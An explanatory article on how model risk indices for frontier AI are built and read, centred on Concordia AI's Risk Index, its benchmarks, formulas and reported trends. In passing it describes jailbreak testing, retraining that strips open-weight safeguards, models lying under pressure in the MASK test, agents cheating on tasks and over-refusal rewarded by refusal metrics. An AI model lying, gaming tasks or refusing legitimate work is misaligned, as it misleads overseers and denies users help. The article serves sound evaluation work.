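# Recurring Risk Indices for Frontier AI Models

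## What a model risk index is and how its arithmetic works

A model risk index is a number that sums up how an AI model did on a fixed set of safety tests. Some tests measure abilities that could help a person cause mass harm, such as breaking into computer systems or troubleshooting work with a dangerous pathogen. Others measure how well the model's protections hold when someone tries to misuse it. The organisation behind an index tests each new generation of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, and scores them on one scale so that readers can compare this year's models with last year's. The fullest example is the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation from Beijing. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 on July 19, 2026, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

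Developers already test their own models. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, outlines the practice. Developers typically check whether a model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate serious cyberattacks, or do AI research on its own. Some also check whether it can deceive people and undermine their control over it. Developers often compare a new model with ones they have already evaluated and draw conclusions about relative risk from the results, such as consistently lower scores on biology tests.

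That comparison is of limited use to outsiders because developers differ so much in what they test and how hard they try. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's report card on AI companies, found documented test programmes at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At xAI it found no data on AI research ability and weak elicitation, which is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. It found little or nothing to assess at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. Such a trial measures how much more a person can do with the model than with other tools such as web search.

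Outside testers can fill part of the gap. In November 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek received an independent evaluation of one of its models, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek commissioned it and agreed the fee in advance. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek had no part in the findings. Such an evaluation can be detailed, but it covers one model at one date. To learn whether models are getting riskier, someone has to run the same tests on each new release and keep the old results.

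### The two scores and the four domains

Most of the data in a model risk index comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. Index makers use benchmarks to build two kinds of score. A capability score measures how well a model performs tasks that would help someone cause harm or help the model itself escape control. A safety score measures how reliably the model refuses harmful requests, resists misuse or behaves honestly. A higher score means a more capable model on the first and a safer model on the second.

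The safety score reflects the model's safeguards, meaning anything that stops a capable model from being used for harm. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they also filter the models' inputs and outputs. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Jailbreaks are inputs designed to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, so testers usually want to know how a model responds to both plain and disguised harmful requests.

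Concordia AI sorts its tests into four domains. Cyber offense covers attacks on computer systems, such as finding a flaw in a program and writing code that exploits it. The biological and chemical domains cover help with weapons of those kinds. Loss of control is the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and cannot readily be corrected or stopped. The vocabulary fits this last domain less well, because there may be no malicious user and so no request to refuse. Testers look instead at the model's own conduct. For example, the security company Gray Swan reports in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks.

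The index has no natural unit, so a value of 24 does not mean a 24 per cent chance of a catastrophe or of anything else. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard on which a group of AI models forecasts catastrophic events every week, gives probabilities but does not score particular models. A higher index value also does not guarantee more harm in practice. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes the second International AI Safety Report's statement that benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict" real-world risk.

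### Building an index step by step

A model risk index is what statisticians call a composite indicator, a kind of number they have long used to compare countries. The United Nations, for example, has published its Human Development Index every year since 1990. The OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre wrote a general guide, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which has ten steps, from defining the subject to presenting the results in charts. A model risk index can be built in five steps: choosing the benchmarks, putting their results on a common scale, weighting them, combining them, and tracking the highest value over time.

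The choice of benchmarks largely determines what the index can show. The OECD advises starting from what one would like to measure and only then asking which data exist. In AI testing it is tempting to do the reverse, since a multiple-choice exam on virology costs far less than a laboratory study with human volunteers. Benchmarks also become less informative over time. If the questions end up in a model's training data, the model may do well from memory, so Gray Swan keeps its questions private.

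Missing data is another problem. By late 2026 Gray Swan had reports on 78 model releases, but its chemical and biological safeguard benchmarks covered 54 models and its benchmark for cheating agents covered 20. Anyone merging these into one index would have to leave models out or estimate the missing scores. The OECD handbook quotes the statisticians Dempster and Rubin, who called estimating missing data "both seductive and dangerous", because a filled-in table looks complete.

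Raw results usually have to be converted to a common scale before they can be averaged. Gray Swan scores safeguards by the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, so lower is better. In a report of November 18, 2026, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7 per cent for chemical weapons and 6.2 per cent for biological weapons. For a refusal rate, higher is better. Before averaging the two measures, one has to subtract 5.7 from 100 to get 94.3, the percentage chance that the safeguard holds.

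Many index makers go further and rescale every benchmark to the same range. The min–max method subtracts the group's lowest score from each model's score and divides the result by the difference between the highest and lowest scores. In an invented example, refusal rates on a test run from 80 to 90 per cent, so a model that refuses 82 per cent of harmful requests scores only 20 out of 100. If a new model with a refusal rate of 60 per cent joins the group, the first model's score rises to 73, even though its answers have not changed. The formula in the OECD handbook avoids this jump by taking the lowest and highest values from a fixed base period, but an outlier in that period will then distort every later edition.

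The index maker then sets the weights, which the OECD handbook says "are essentially value judgements", whatever method produces them. Most composite indicators give every component the same weight. That can be a considered choice, but it can also hide the lack of any basis for a better one, and it does not always give each skill equal influence. If a maker averages four biology benchmarks, and three test textbook knowledge while the fourth tests laboratory troubleshooting, knowledge makes up three quarters of the biology score. Correlations can help identify overlap between components, but they cannot settle whether to change the weights. The handbook notes that in an index of firms' readiness for online business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003. A maker could treat this as double counting and cut the weights, or decide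 that the two figures measure different things and keep them.

The simplest way to combine weighted scores is to average them, but this lets a strong result offset a weak one. Suppose one model refuses 99 per cent of plain harmful requests but withstands only 41 per cent of jailbreaks, while another manages 70 per cent on both (these figures are also invented). Both average 70, although the first would be more useful to a malicious user who knows a few jailbreaks. A geometric mean, which multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, gives the first model about 64 and the second 70. The OECD handbook recommends geometric methods to index makers who want less of this offsetting, and other methods to those who want none.

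The last step is often to plot a cumulative maximum, the highest value that any model released up to a given date has reached. If four models come out one after another with values of 18, 24, 12 and 30, the cumulative maximum runs 18, 24, 24, 30, and the third model does not affect it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) draws lines of this sort for capabilities in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, with a step up whenever a new model beats the best so far. A cumulative maximum makes sense for capabilities but is harder to interpret for risk. An old, risky model may still be in circulation, especially if it is an open-weight model, whose parameters people can download and keep. But the line also stays up if the developer has withdrawn the model or repaired its safeguards. The line can even rise because the index maker has begun to test models from a developer it previously left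 out.

### Two invented models and three formulas

An example with made-up scores shows how much the formula matters. Model X scores 90 for capability and 80 for safety, while Model Y scores 40 for both, so X is far more capable and much better protected. Concordia AI has its own formula for combining such a pair of scores into one Risk Index. The table instead uses three simple formulas that an index maker might reasonably choose.

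| Formula (invented scores) | Model X | Model Y | Riskier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability × (1 − safety/100) | 18 | 24 | Y |
| Mean of capability and (100 − safety) | 55 | 50 | X |
| Capability × (1 − 0.5 × safety/100) | 54 | 32 | X |

The first formula multiplies capability by the share of protection that is missing. X lacks 20 per cent, so it scores 90 × 0.2 = 18. Y lacks 60 per cent, so it scores 40 × 0.6 = 24. The second formula averages capability and the missing percentage, which gives X (90 + 20)/2 = 55 and Y (40 + 60)/2 = 50. The third gives safeguards half weight, so a perfect safety score would only halve the index. X then scores 90 × 0.6 = 54 and Y scores 40 × 0.8 = 32.

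Each formula reflects a different assumption about what makes a model dangerous. Under the full product, a model is risky only if it has both dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, so a perfect safety score gives a risk of zero however able the model is. This relies heavily on the safeguard test, particularly for an open-weight model, whose users can alter its safeguards. Under the mean, a model with no dangerous abilities and no safeguards scores 50, which is hard to defend because there is nothing for safeguards to hold back. Halving the safety score assumes that some danger remains even with excellent safeguards, but arithmetic can't determine how much.

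Arithmetic can show how fragile a ranking is. Suppose safeguards count for some fraction k in the product, where k = 1 gives the first formula and k = 0.5 the third. X and Y tie when 90 × (1 − 0.8k) equals 40 × (1 − 0.4k), which happens at k of about 0.89, so Y is the riskier model only if safeguards are counted at nearly full value. The mean is also sensitive to its weights. X leads at equal weights, but if capability's share drops from 50 to 40 per cent, X gets 48 and Y gets 52. A reader who sees only "X 18, Y 24" can't tell how small a change would reverse the order. The OECD handbook recommends that index makers vary the weights, the scaling, the list of components and the method of combining them, and publish the range of results beside the headline figure.

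With the full product, a percentage rise in the index means little without the starting value. If capability stays at 90 and the safety score falls from 95 to 80, the index rises fourfold, from 4.5 to 18, because the unprotected share grows from 5 to 20 per cent. Under the mean, the same fall raises the index by only about 16 per cent, from 47.5 to 55. A 15-point fall in the safety score from 40 to 25 also adds 13.5 points to the product, but this is a rise of only a quarter, from 54 to 67.5. Small measurement errors also have a large proportional effect when the safety score is high. If a safety score of 95 could really be anything from 93 to 97, the index for this model could be anything from 2.7 to 6.3.

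### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades companies rather than models, leaves the weighting of indicators to human reviewers. For the Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, seven experts reviewed evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators include whistleblower protection, published safety frameworks and plans for controlling far more capable systems. Each reviewer gave letter grades in the domains they knew, with no fixed weights for the indicators inside a domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain and then averaged the domains, so the ten indicators under information sharing together count for as much as the four under existential safety. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot work out which indicators influenced a reviewer. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66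 on a scale where an A is 4.0), ahead of OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The evidence is mostly public, and the institute concedes that it cannot verify what companies claim. The technology site eWEEK, in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), considered the result more useful for judging vendors' governance than for ranking products. The make-up of the index supports that view, since only four of the 37 indicators are safety benchmarks for models. Alibaba Cloud's benchmark results were better than reviewers had expected and helped it to a C- for current harms, but it got an F for risk assessment and a D- overall.

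## How Concordia AI builds its Risk Index

Concordia AI describes itself as an independent social enterprise. Besides running its monitoring platform, it writes guidance for AI developers, sometimes with them. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) advise developers on managing the risks of models that anyone can download. Five of the contributors work at Concordia AI and three at Z.ai, a Chinese developer that releases such models. The document accompanies a more general framework that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute.

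These ties matter because the platform scores developers that Concordia AI also works with. DeepSeek's models were in the first edition, and DeepSeek later paid for the evaluation of V4 Pro. Concordia AI would find it hard to favour a client in the test results, since the tests it has named are public and a sceptic could rerun them. It has more discretion in choosing and weighting the tests, and outsiders can check those choices only if they know the method.

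The first edition, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and the makers of Grok, Qwen, MiniMax and Hunyuan. Concordia AI's headline trend was the cumulative maximum of the Risk Index in each of its four domains.

Concordia AI tests models in particular settings, as names like "GPT-5 (high)" and "Claude Sonnet 4.5 Reasoning" show. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer, and often does better with more computing power for those steps. According to Computer Weekly, the second International AI Safety Report attributes capability gains in the year before its publication to this technique. A capability score therefore applies to a model at a given reasoning setting. An attacker with a bigger budget may get more out of the same model, and a tester who chose a low setting to save money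 would make it look safer than it is.

### The tests

Concordia AI named nine benchmarks when it presented its first results. The table sorts them by domain and by the score they contribute to.

| Domain | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | WMDP (cyber part), CyberSecEval 2 (exploitation part), Cybench | none named |
| Biological | BioLP-bench, LAB-Bench (two parts) | SciKnowEval, SOSBench (biology part) |
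| Chemical | WMDP (chemistry part) | SOSBench (chemistry part) |
| Loss of control | none named | MASK |
| No single domain | | StrongREJECT |

The table lists no safety test for cyber offense and no capability test for loss of control. A Risk Index needs both a capability score and a safety score in every domain, so either the full list of tests is longer or some tests serve several domains. StrongREJECT, a general test of resistance to jailbreaks, could supply the safety score for cyber offense, but none of the listed tests could supply a capability score for loss of control.

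The three cyber tests are increasingly close to a real attack. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released it in 2024 with academic and industry partners. The question writers left out truly dangerous details and asked about related topics instead, on the theory that a model that knows the related topics probably knows the dangerous details too. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses at random scores about 25 per cent.

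In the exploitation part of Meta's CyberSecEval 2, the model receives the source code of a small program with a flaw and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. It gets partial credit for coming close. Meta generates the programs automatically with random variations, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. But the programs are much smaller than real software, where an attacker first has to find the flaw among a lot of harmless code.

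Cybench, from researchers at Stanford University, contains 40 tasks from capture-the-flag competitions, in which contestants break into a system to find a hidden string of text, the flag. The model works as an agent, typing commands, reading the output and trying something else if a command fails. If every task counts equally, each is worth 2.5 points on a scale of 100. Cybench is the most realistic of the three, though competition designers always make sure the system can be broken into.

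The biology tests measure skill in ordinary laboratory work. BioLP-bench takes real laboratory protocols and inserts a mistake that would make the experiment fail. The model has to find the mistake and explain it in its own words. LAB-Bench, by the research nonprofit FutureHouse, uses multiple-choice questions. Concordia AI highlighted its questions on reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences, and those on planning how to assemble pieces of DNA in several steps. Human experts have taken these tests too, so Concordia AI can report whether a model does better than they did.

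None of this is about weapons, but it counts towards risk because practical laboratory problems are a large part of what stops an amateur from making a pathogen, and a model that can fix a failed cloning experiment might help solve them. The same skill helps honest graduate students. A capability score doesn't measure who will use the model, so it rises by the same amount whether the improvement is used for legitimate research or to make a pathogen.

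Concordia AI measured biological safeguards with two tests, both of which give a refusal rate. SciKnowEval, by a team at Zhejiang University, is a broad test of scientific knowledge that includes harmful questions a model should refuse. SOSBench consists of harmful requests in six scientific fields, based on terms from laws and regulations on hazardous substances.

In the first edition, 40 per cent of the models refused more than four fifths of the harmful questions on SciKnowEval, but only 15 per cent did so on the biology part of SOSBench. This is probably because the SOSBench requests are harder to recognise as harmful, or because they include more borderline cases that developers do not want their models to refuse. Many models would therefore get a very different safety score depending on which of the two tests an index used.

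For chemistry, the index names one test of capability and one of refusal. Concordia AI found that scores on the capability test, WMDP's chemistry questions, differ little between models. If nearly all models have the same capability score, their ranking in the chemical domain depends almost entirely on refusals, with models that refuse less ranked as riskier. The multiple-choice questions may be too easy to separate the models, and a harder test of chemical skill might change the ranking considerably.

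Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, led the development of StrongREJECT because earlier testers had often counted a jailbreak as successful whenever the model did not refuse, even if its answer was useless. In StrongREJECT, a second AI model grades each answer. Refusals score zero, and other answers score higher the more specific and convincing they are. Concordia AI ran 31 jailbreak methods and reverses the scale, so a higher score means stronger safeguards.

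MASK, also from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests honesty. To distinguish lies from mistakes, it first uses neutral questions to find out what the model believes. It then puts the model in a situation where lying is convenient, such as playing the press officer of a company in trouble and answering a journalist. The model has lied if its answer contradicts its belief, but not if it dodges the question.

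Concordia AI calls honesty an important proxy and an early warning sign for loss of control, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. This is reasonable, but in MASK the pressure to lie usually comes from the instructions, so a model that lies is often doing what its user seems to want. That looks more like excessive obedience than loss of control. A model could also be truthful in conversation and still do things its operators have forbidden when it works as an agent. MASK is useful evidence about one kind of bad conduct, but it would be too narrow to support the whole safety side of this domain.

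### From test results to one number

Concordia AI summarised the first edition in ten findings. They cover trends in the Risk Index, the best scores on particular tests and the share of models above certain scores. They omit the formula that combines capability and safety, the weights within and between those two scores, the normalisation method and a full set of scores for any one model, so readers cannot recompute a model's index from them.

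The GPT and Claude families had consistently low Risk Indices in all four domains, even though models from the same families were among the best at biology. GPT-5 had the top score on DNA and protein sequences, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat human experts at planning cloning experiments. The formula must give such capable models a lot of credit for their safeguards to rate them as low risk.

The next table applies this to two invented models. The first has a capability score of 90 and a safety score of 95, and the second scores 60 on both. "Missing safety" is 100 minus the safety score.

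| Formula (invented scores) | Able, well guarded | Middling |
|---|---|---|
| Capability × missing safety/100 | 4.5 | 24 |
| Equal average of capability and missing safety | 47.5 | 50 |
| Capability × (1 − 0.5 × safety/100) | 47 | 42 |
| Average with 80 per cent of the weight on missing safety | 22 | 44 |

The first formula, the full product, and the last, which adds the two scores instead of multiplying them, both fit Concordia AI's pattern easily. The other two fit badly because they give the able model an index about as high as the middling model's, or higher. The published pattern therefore makes those two less plausible, but it does not identify the right formula.

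The two formulas that fit would give weak models different scores. A model with no dangerous abilities and no safeguards would get 80 out of 100 under the lopsided average and zero under the product. The product also reduces the effect of a flaw in simple refusal tests. A weak model fails these tests if it tries to answer a harmful question, even when its answer is wrong, but under the product its low capability score makes those failures count for less.

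However, the product treats the safety score as the share of danger that safeguards remove, and a determined attacker will try more than once. Suppose each jailbreak attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent. Someone who tries 50 times has a 92 per cent chance of getting through at least once. A safety score of 95 would cut the index by 95 per cent, although the safeguards would do little to stop this person. Attempts are not fully independent, as a model may refuse some requests however often it gets them, so the real chance lies somewhere between 5 and 92 per cent. Providers can also notice and block a customer who makes 50 such attempts. Still, the product understates the risk from models with strong but imperfect safeguards when the attacker is patient.

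The weights inside the capability score matter too. In the first edition, the best scores on the three cyber tests were 88.0 on WMDP, 91.7 on CyberSecEval 2 and 40.0 on Cybench. These may come from different models, but if one model had all three, a plain average would give it a capability score of 73.2. An index could reasonably count Cybench double, because it is closest to a real attack, and the score would then be 64.9. The best scores on the first two tests are also already close to the maximum. If models keep getting better at hacking, most of the improvement can show up only in Cybench, which makes up a third of a plain average, so the capability score will understate it.

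Normalization raises a similar problem at the bottom of the scale. A model that knows nothing about cybersecurity would score about 25 on WMDP by guessing and zero on Cybench. A plain average of raw scores would give it about 8 points for cyber offense. Subtracting 25 from each WMDP score and dividing by 0.75 corrects for guessing. This changes the weakest models' scores most, and lowers the top WMDP score only from 88 to 84. An index maker could instead compare models with human experts where the data exist. GPT-5 scored 71.5 on the DNA and protein questions against 79 for experts, or about 91 per cent of the expert score.

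Averaging lets strong and weak results offset each other, which matters here because the models are so uneven. Computer Weekly reports that the second International AI Safety Report calls their abilities "jagged", because leading systems do some hard tasks well and fail at simpler ones. An attacker who needs only one dangerous skill can use a model that has it but is very bad at all the others, whatever its average.

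### The Risk Pareto Frontier

Concordia AI also compares models without the formula, using what it calls the Risk Pareto Frontier. A model is on this frontier if no other model has both a higher capability score and a lower safety score. The frontier contains the worst available trade-offs, rather than the best ones as it normally would in economics, because high capability and low safety both point towards risk.

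This example adds two invented models, Z and W, to X and Y from the earlier comparison of formulas. The last column gives the index under the full product.

| Model | Capability | Safety | On the frontier? | Full product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 80 | yes | 18 |
| Z | 85 | 30 | yes | 59.5 |
| Y | 40 | 40 | no | 24 |
| W | 5 | 10 | yes | 4.5 |

Y drops out because Z is both more capable and less safe. X stays because no other model is more capable. W stays because no other model is less safe, although W can hardly do anything.

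The riskiest model will be somewhere on the frontier under any formula in which the index goes up with capability and down with safety. Outsiders can therefore use the frontier without knowing Concordia AI's formula, agreeing with it, or deciding how much a point of safety is worth in points of capability.

But the other models on the frontier aren't necessarily dangerous, and models off it can be riskier. W is on the frontier with an index of 4.5, while Y is off it with an index of 24. The most capable model is always on the frontier, even if it has the best safeguards. Concordia AI found that most models on its frontier were reasoning models, which is a fair sign that reasoning raised capability without a matching gain in safety.

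The frontier also depends on how the index maker averages several tests into a capability score, since a different weight for Cybench could move a model on or off it. Measurement error could also move a model. If two models have capability scores of 71 and 70, rerunning the tests might reverse their order and push one of them off the frontier. Concordia AI could reduce this problem by requiring a minimum gap before one model counts as beating another.

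### Refusal as the measure of safeguards

Most of the named safety tests measure whether a model declines a harmful request or withstands a jailbreak. Refusal is a sensible place to start because it is easy to test from outside, the test works the same way for every developer, and a model that readily answers harmful questions plainly has a problem. But refusal is only part of what keeps a model from doing harm, and measuring it can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

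A developer may let only verified customers use its best model, watch for suspicious behaviour and close the accounts of people who misuse it. Tse and colleagues list gating access, monitoring use and rolling back a release among the controls a developer keeps as long as it does not publish the weights. A tester who sends a fixed list of harmful questions from a normal account will see little of these controls. Two models with the same refusal rate can therefore present quite different risks, and the index may overstate the risk of the one whose developer controls access more carefully.

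The error goes the other way when a model refuses questions in the capability tests. Suppose a model could solve 80 per cent of the items in a cyber test but refuses a quarter of the items as too dangerous, with refusals spread evenly across easy and hard ones. It then scores 60 per cent. The refusals lower its capability score and probably raise its safety score, so the index counts the same safeguard twice. A working jailbreak would restore the full 80 per cent. Testers can avoid this error by checking the capability answers for refusals and repeating the test with another prompt, or with a version of the model that does not refuse, if the developer will provide one.

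Averaging over jailbreaks is another weak point. A model that fully resists 28 of the 31 methods and fails completely against the other three gets a plain average of about 90, but an attacker can just use one of those three. The lowest score against any single method would be a better guide to what a skilled attacker can get, while the average is a reasonable guide to what happens when someone tries a jailbreak at random. Both numbers are useful, and Concordia AI already has them if it keeps the results for each method.

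Refusal rates also reward models that refuse too much. A model that declined every question about bacteria would have perfect biological safeguards by this measure but would be useless to a hospital. CyberSecEval 2 separately measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, but Concordia AI did not name this test among its results. Leaving it out is defensible because excessive refusals do not make catastrophe more likely. However, developers who care about their ranking may train their models to refuse more, making them less useful to legitimate researchers.

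### Open-weight models

All these problems get worse once a developer publishes the weights, because the safety score describes the model as released and users can then change it. Tse and colleagues explain that malicious users can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards and share the altered copy with many others. Harmless retraining can also weaken the safeguards. Some common datasets have this effect, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents may erode its refusals without noticing. If the developer later finds a flaw, it can publish a repaired version but can't make anyone install it.

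The largest open-weight models should still get some credit for their safeguards. Tse and colleagues point out that running and retraining these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so the risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors. For a lone amateur, the original safeguards may still matter, at least until someone else publishes an altered copy and a cheap service to run it.

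An index maker has to decide how much credit, from none to full, to give an open-weight model for its safeguards, and the choice greatly affects the model's index. Suppose a proprietary model and an open-weight model both score 60 for capability and 80 for safety. With full credit, both have an index of 12. With half credit, the open-weight model's index is 36, and with no credit it is 60.

Concordia AI does not say in the first edition's ten findings whether it makes such an adjustment in the Risk Index. It reports that open-weight and proprietary models have generally similar capability and safety scores. Users can see from these scores how the models behave as downloaded, but policymakers can't use them to predict how the models will behave for someone who wants to misuse them.

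In the framework, Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set the capability levels that trigger extra precautions lower for open-weight models, because the same dangerous skill is more likely to lead to misuse when nobody controls access. They apply this reasoning to misuse and accidents but not to loss of control, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing the weights makes it worse. An index built on the same view would discount safeguards for open-weight models in the cyber, biological and chemical domains, but not in the loss-of-control domain.

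I'm not sure the exception is safe, given Tse and colleagues' own evidence that ordinary retraining can erode safety training. If developers train models to be honest, retraining could weaken that too, and honesty is the only measure named for this domain. Tse and colleagues say they will revise their list of risks if evidence of such an effect appears.

The index also leaves out the benefits of publishing weights. Tse and colleagues note that defenders can run open-weight models on their own machines to look for flaws in their software, and the cyber capability that raises a model's index also makes it useful to them. The omission is reasonable for a measure of risk, but a government deciding whether to restrict open-weight models would need to consider the benefits as well as the risks.

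### Version 2.0 and its threshold

Concordia AI presented version 2.0 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. On August 12, about three weeks later, its newsletter, AI Safety in China, ran the headline "risk indices rise severalfold as multiple models cross key threshold". The headline does not define the threshold or give its value. It also does not show how much of the rise comes from more dangerous models and how much from changes to the tests, the formula or the scale.

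Concordia AI defines "threshold" in its other work. Tse and colleagues describe risk thresholds as boundaries for unacceptable risk that guide decisions about releasing a model, and they adopt two kinds from the framework with Shanghai AI Lab. Red lines are outcomes that nobody should accept. Yellow lines are early warnings, and a developer whose model reaches one should strengthen its safety and security measures. The headline does not connect the platform's threshold to either kind.

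Anyone who wants to base a rule on the key threshold needs to know whether it is a yellow line or a value on the Risk Index. A model that crosses a yellow line has shown a specific worrying ability, and its developer ought to respond. But a model could cross a Risk Index value without any new ability, because its refusal rate fell or because Concordia AI adopted a harder jailbreak test.

The word "severalfold" is a little more informative, at least if the scale still runs from 0 to 100. An equal average of capability and missing safety can triple only if it starts at 33 or lower. If the index is a product that counts safeguards at half weight, the largest possible fall in safety only doubles it, and capability must account for the rest of a threefold rise. A product that counts safeguards at full weight has no such limit, and a modest fall from a high safety score can triple it. A severalfold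 rise is therefore easiest to explain by a formula that gives safeguards nearly full credit, or by a change of scale.

Separating the two requires old models' scores under both versions. Suppose a model had an index of 10 in version 1 and gets 25 in version 2.0, and a newer model gets 50 in version 2.0. The published figures would show a fivefold rise across versions, but under version 2.0 alone the index only doubled. When statistical offices revise a price index, they calculate both series for an overlapping period. Concordia AI could do the same by running a few of its 2025 models through the new tests.

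## What Concordia AI's reports found

Concordia AI calls its platform the first in China to monitor catastrophic risks from many developers' models. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, concluded that risks had risen sharply within a year. It published a report for the first quarter of 2026 on May 29 and launched version 2.0 of the platform in July. It is unclear whether it published one for the fourth quarter of 2025.

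### Record highs in 2025

The evidence for the sharp rise was that the cumulative maximum of the Risk Index reached new highs in all four domains. The table shows the rise over one year and the model families whose indices changed most.

| Domain | Rise in the cumulative maximum | Families that moved most |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | 31% | DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose, then fell |
| Biological | 38% | Hunyuan rose steeply; DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose, then fell |
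| Chemical | 17% | DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose, then fell |
| Loss of control | 50% | Grok rose sharply |

OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models are missing from the last column because their indices stayed low throughout.

The percentages don't show which domain is the most dangerous, because Concordia AI's ten findings include no starting values. For example, a 50 per cent rise from 10 adds 5 points, while a 17 per cent rise from 50 adds 8.5. Each percentage also compares only the riskiest model at the time of the report with the riskiest model a year earlier, and the two may come from different developers.

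Judging by the family trends, GPT and Claude probably did not set the records. Hunyuan, from the Chinese company Tencent, may have set the biological record, and xAI's Grok the one for loss of control. In cyber offense and chemistry, the obvious candidates are the early peaks of DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen. But Concordia AI covered 15 developers and described trends for only seven families, so a model it did not single out could hold any of these records.

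The risk indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax probably fell because their developers strengthened the safeguards. If the method stays the same, a family's index can fall only if its newer models are less capable or better protected, and developers seldom release a flagship that is less capable than the last one. The indices fell only in the three domains where a malicious user asks for help, which are also the domains where developers can train a model to refuse.

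### What the models could do

The best cyber scores rose quickly on all three benchmarks.

| Cyber benchmark | Best score a year earlier | Best score in the 2025 Q3 report | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (knowledge questions) | 68.9 | 88.0 | 28% |
| CyberSecEval 2 (exploiting a flaw) | 55.4 | 91.7 | 66% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 25.0 | 40.0 | 60% |

The relative rises in the last column are easy to misread. The best Cybench score rose by 60 per cent, but if the benchmark's 40 tasks count equally, that is a rise from 10 tasks solved to 16. The knowledge test had the smallest relative rise, but after the correction for guessing, its best score rose by 44 per cent, from about 59 to 84.

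In biology, Concordia AI could compare the models with human experts. Four models, including OpenAI's small o4-mini, beat the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and two beat them at planning cloning experiments. On DNA and protein sequences, even the best model, GPT-5, remained somewhat behind the experts. The o4-mini result matters for policy because it suggests that troubleshooting skill was not confined to the largest and most expensive models, so an amateur with a modest budget could have had access to it.

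Chemistry changed much less. Scores on WMDP's chemistry questions rose slightly over the year.

### How well the safeguards held

The next table gives the share of models with strong and weak results on each of the five safety tests.

| Safety test | Strong results | Weak results |
|---|---|---|
| SciKnowEval (harmful biology questions) | 40% of models refused over 80% | 35% refused under 50% |
| SOSBench, biology | 15% refused over 80% | 35% refused under 20% |
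| SOSBench, chemistry | 30% refused over 80% | 25% refused under 40% |
| StrongREJECT (jailbreaks) | 40% scored above 80 | 20% scored below 60 |
| MASK (honesty) | four models scored above 80 | 30% scored below 50 |

The cut-off for a weak result differs from test to test, so most figures in the last column are not directly comparable. However, SOSBench's biology and chemistry results can be compared. In biology, 35 per cent of the models refused less than a fifth of the requests, so at least 35 per cent refused less than two fifths. In chemistry, 25 per cent refused less than two fifths. Models were therefore worse at refusing biological requests than chemical ones at both ends of the range.

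Even the strong results leave a lot of room for misuse. A model that refuses 81 per cent of harmful requests still answers about one in five, even without repeated attempts.

Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 on the jailbreak test, which helps explain their low indices. Their scores also show that highly capable models could strongly resist known jailbreaks in 2025, so weak safeguards in other models were not an unavoidable result of capability. However, the shares count every model equally, so a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users affects these percentages no more than a model few people have heard of.

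### What pushed the indices up

An index can rise because models become more capable, their safeguards weaken, or the index maker changes its method. A change of method is the least likely explanation for the rises in the first report. Concordia AI published the whole year's trend at once and had no earlier edition to match, so it could score the old and new models in the same way.

Growing capability is enough to explain the 31 per cent rise in Concordia AI's cyber offense index, without any weakening of safeguards. The plain average of the three best benchmark scores rose by 47 per cent, from 49.8 to 73.2. If the index is capability multiplied by missing safety, it should also rise by 47 per cent when safeguards stay the same. This comparison is rough, because the model with the highest index may not have had the best benchmark scores.

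The rise in the chemical index is harder to explain, because capability rose only slightly and refusal rates barely improved. If the riskiest model's capability score went from 70 to 74, a gain of about 6 per cent, the product could rise by 17 per cent only if the new riskiest model also refused less than the old one, with a safety score of about 22 instead of 30. One developer with poor safeguards could produce this result even if all the others stayed the same. Scaling could also explain the rise. If Concordia AI stretches the narrow range of chemistry scores to run from 0 to 100, a four-point gain between models can become a much larger gap in the index.

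The biological rise could also have happened without any developer weakening its safeguards. If a developer's models have always had poor refusals, its next model can set a record just by catching up in biological skill. In 2025, more than a third of models refused fewer than a fifth of SOSBench's biology requests, so there were many candidates. Hunyuan's steep rise could be explained this way or by a fall in its refusal rate.

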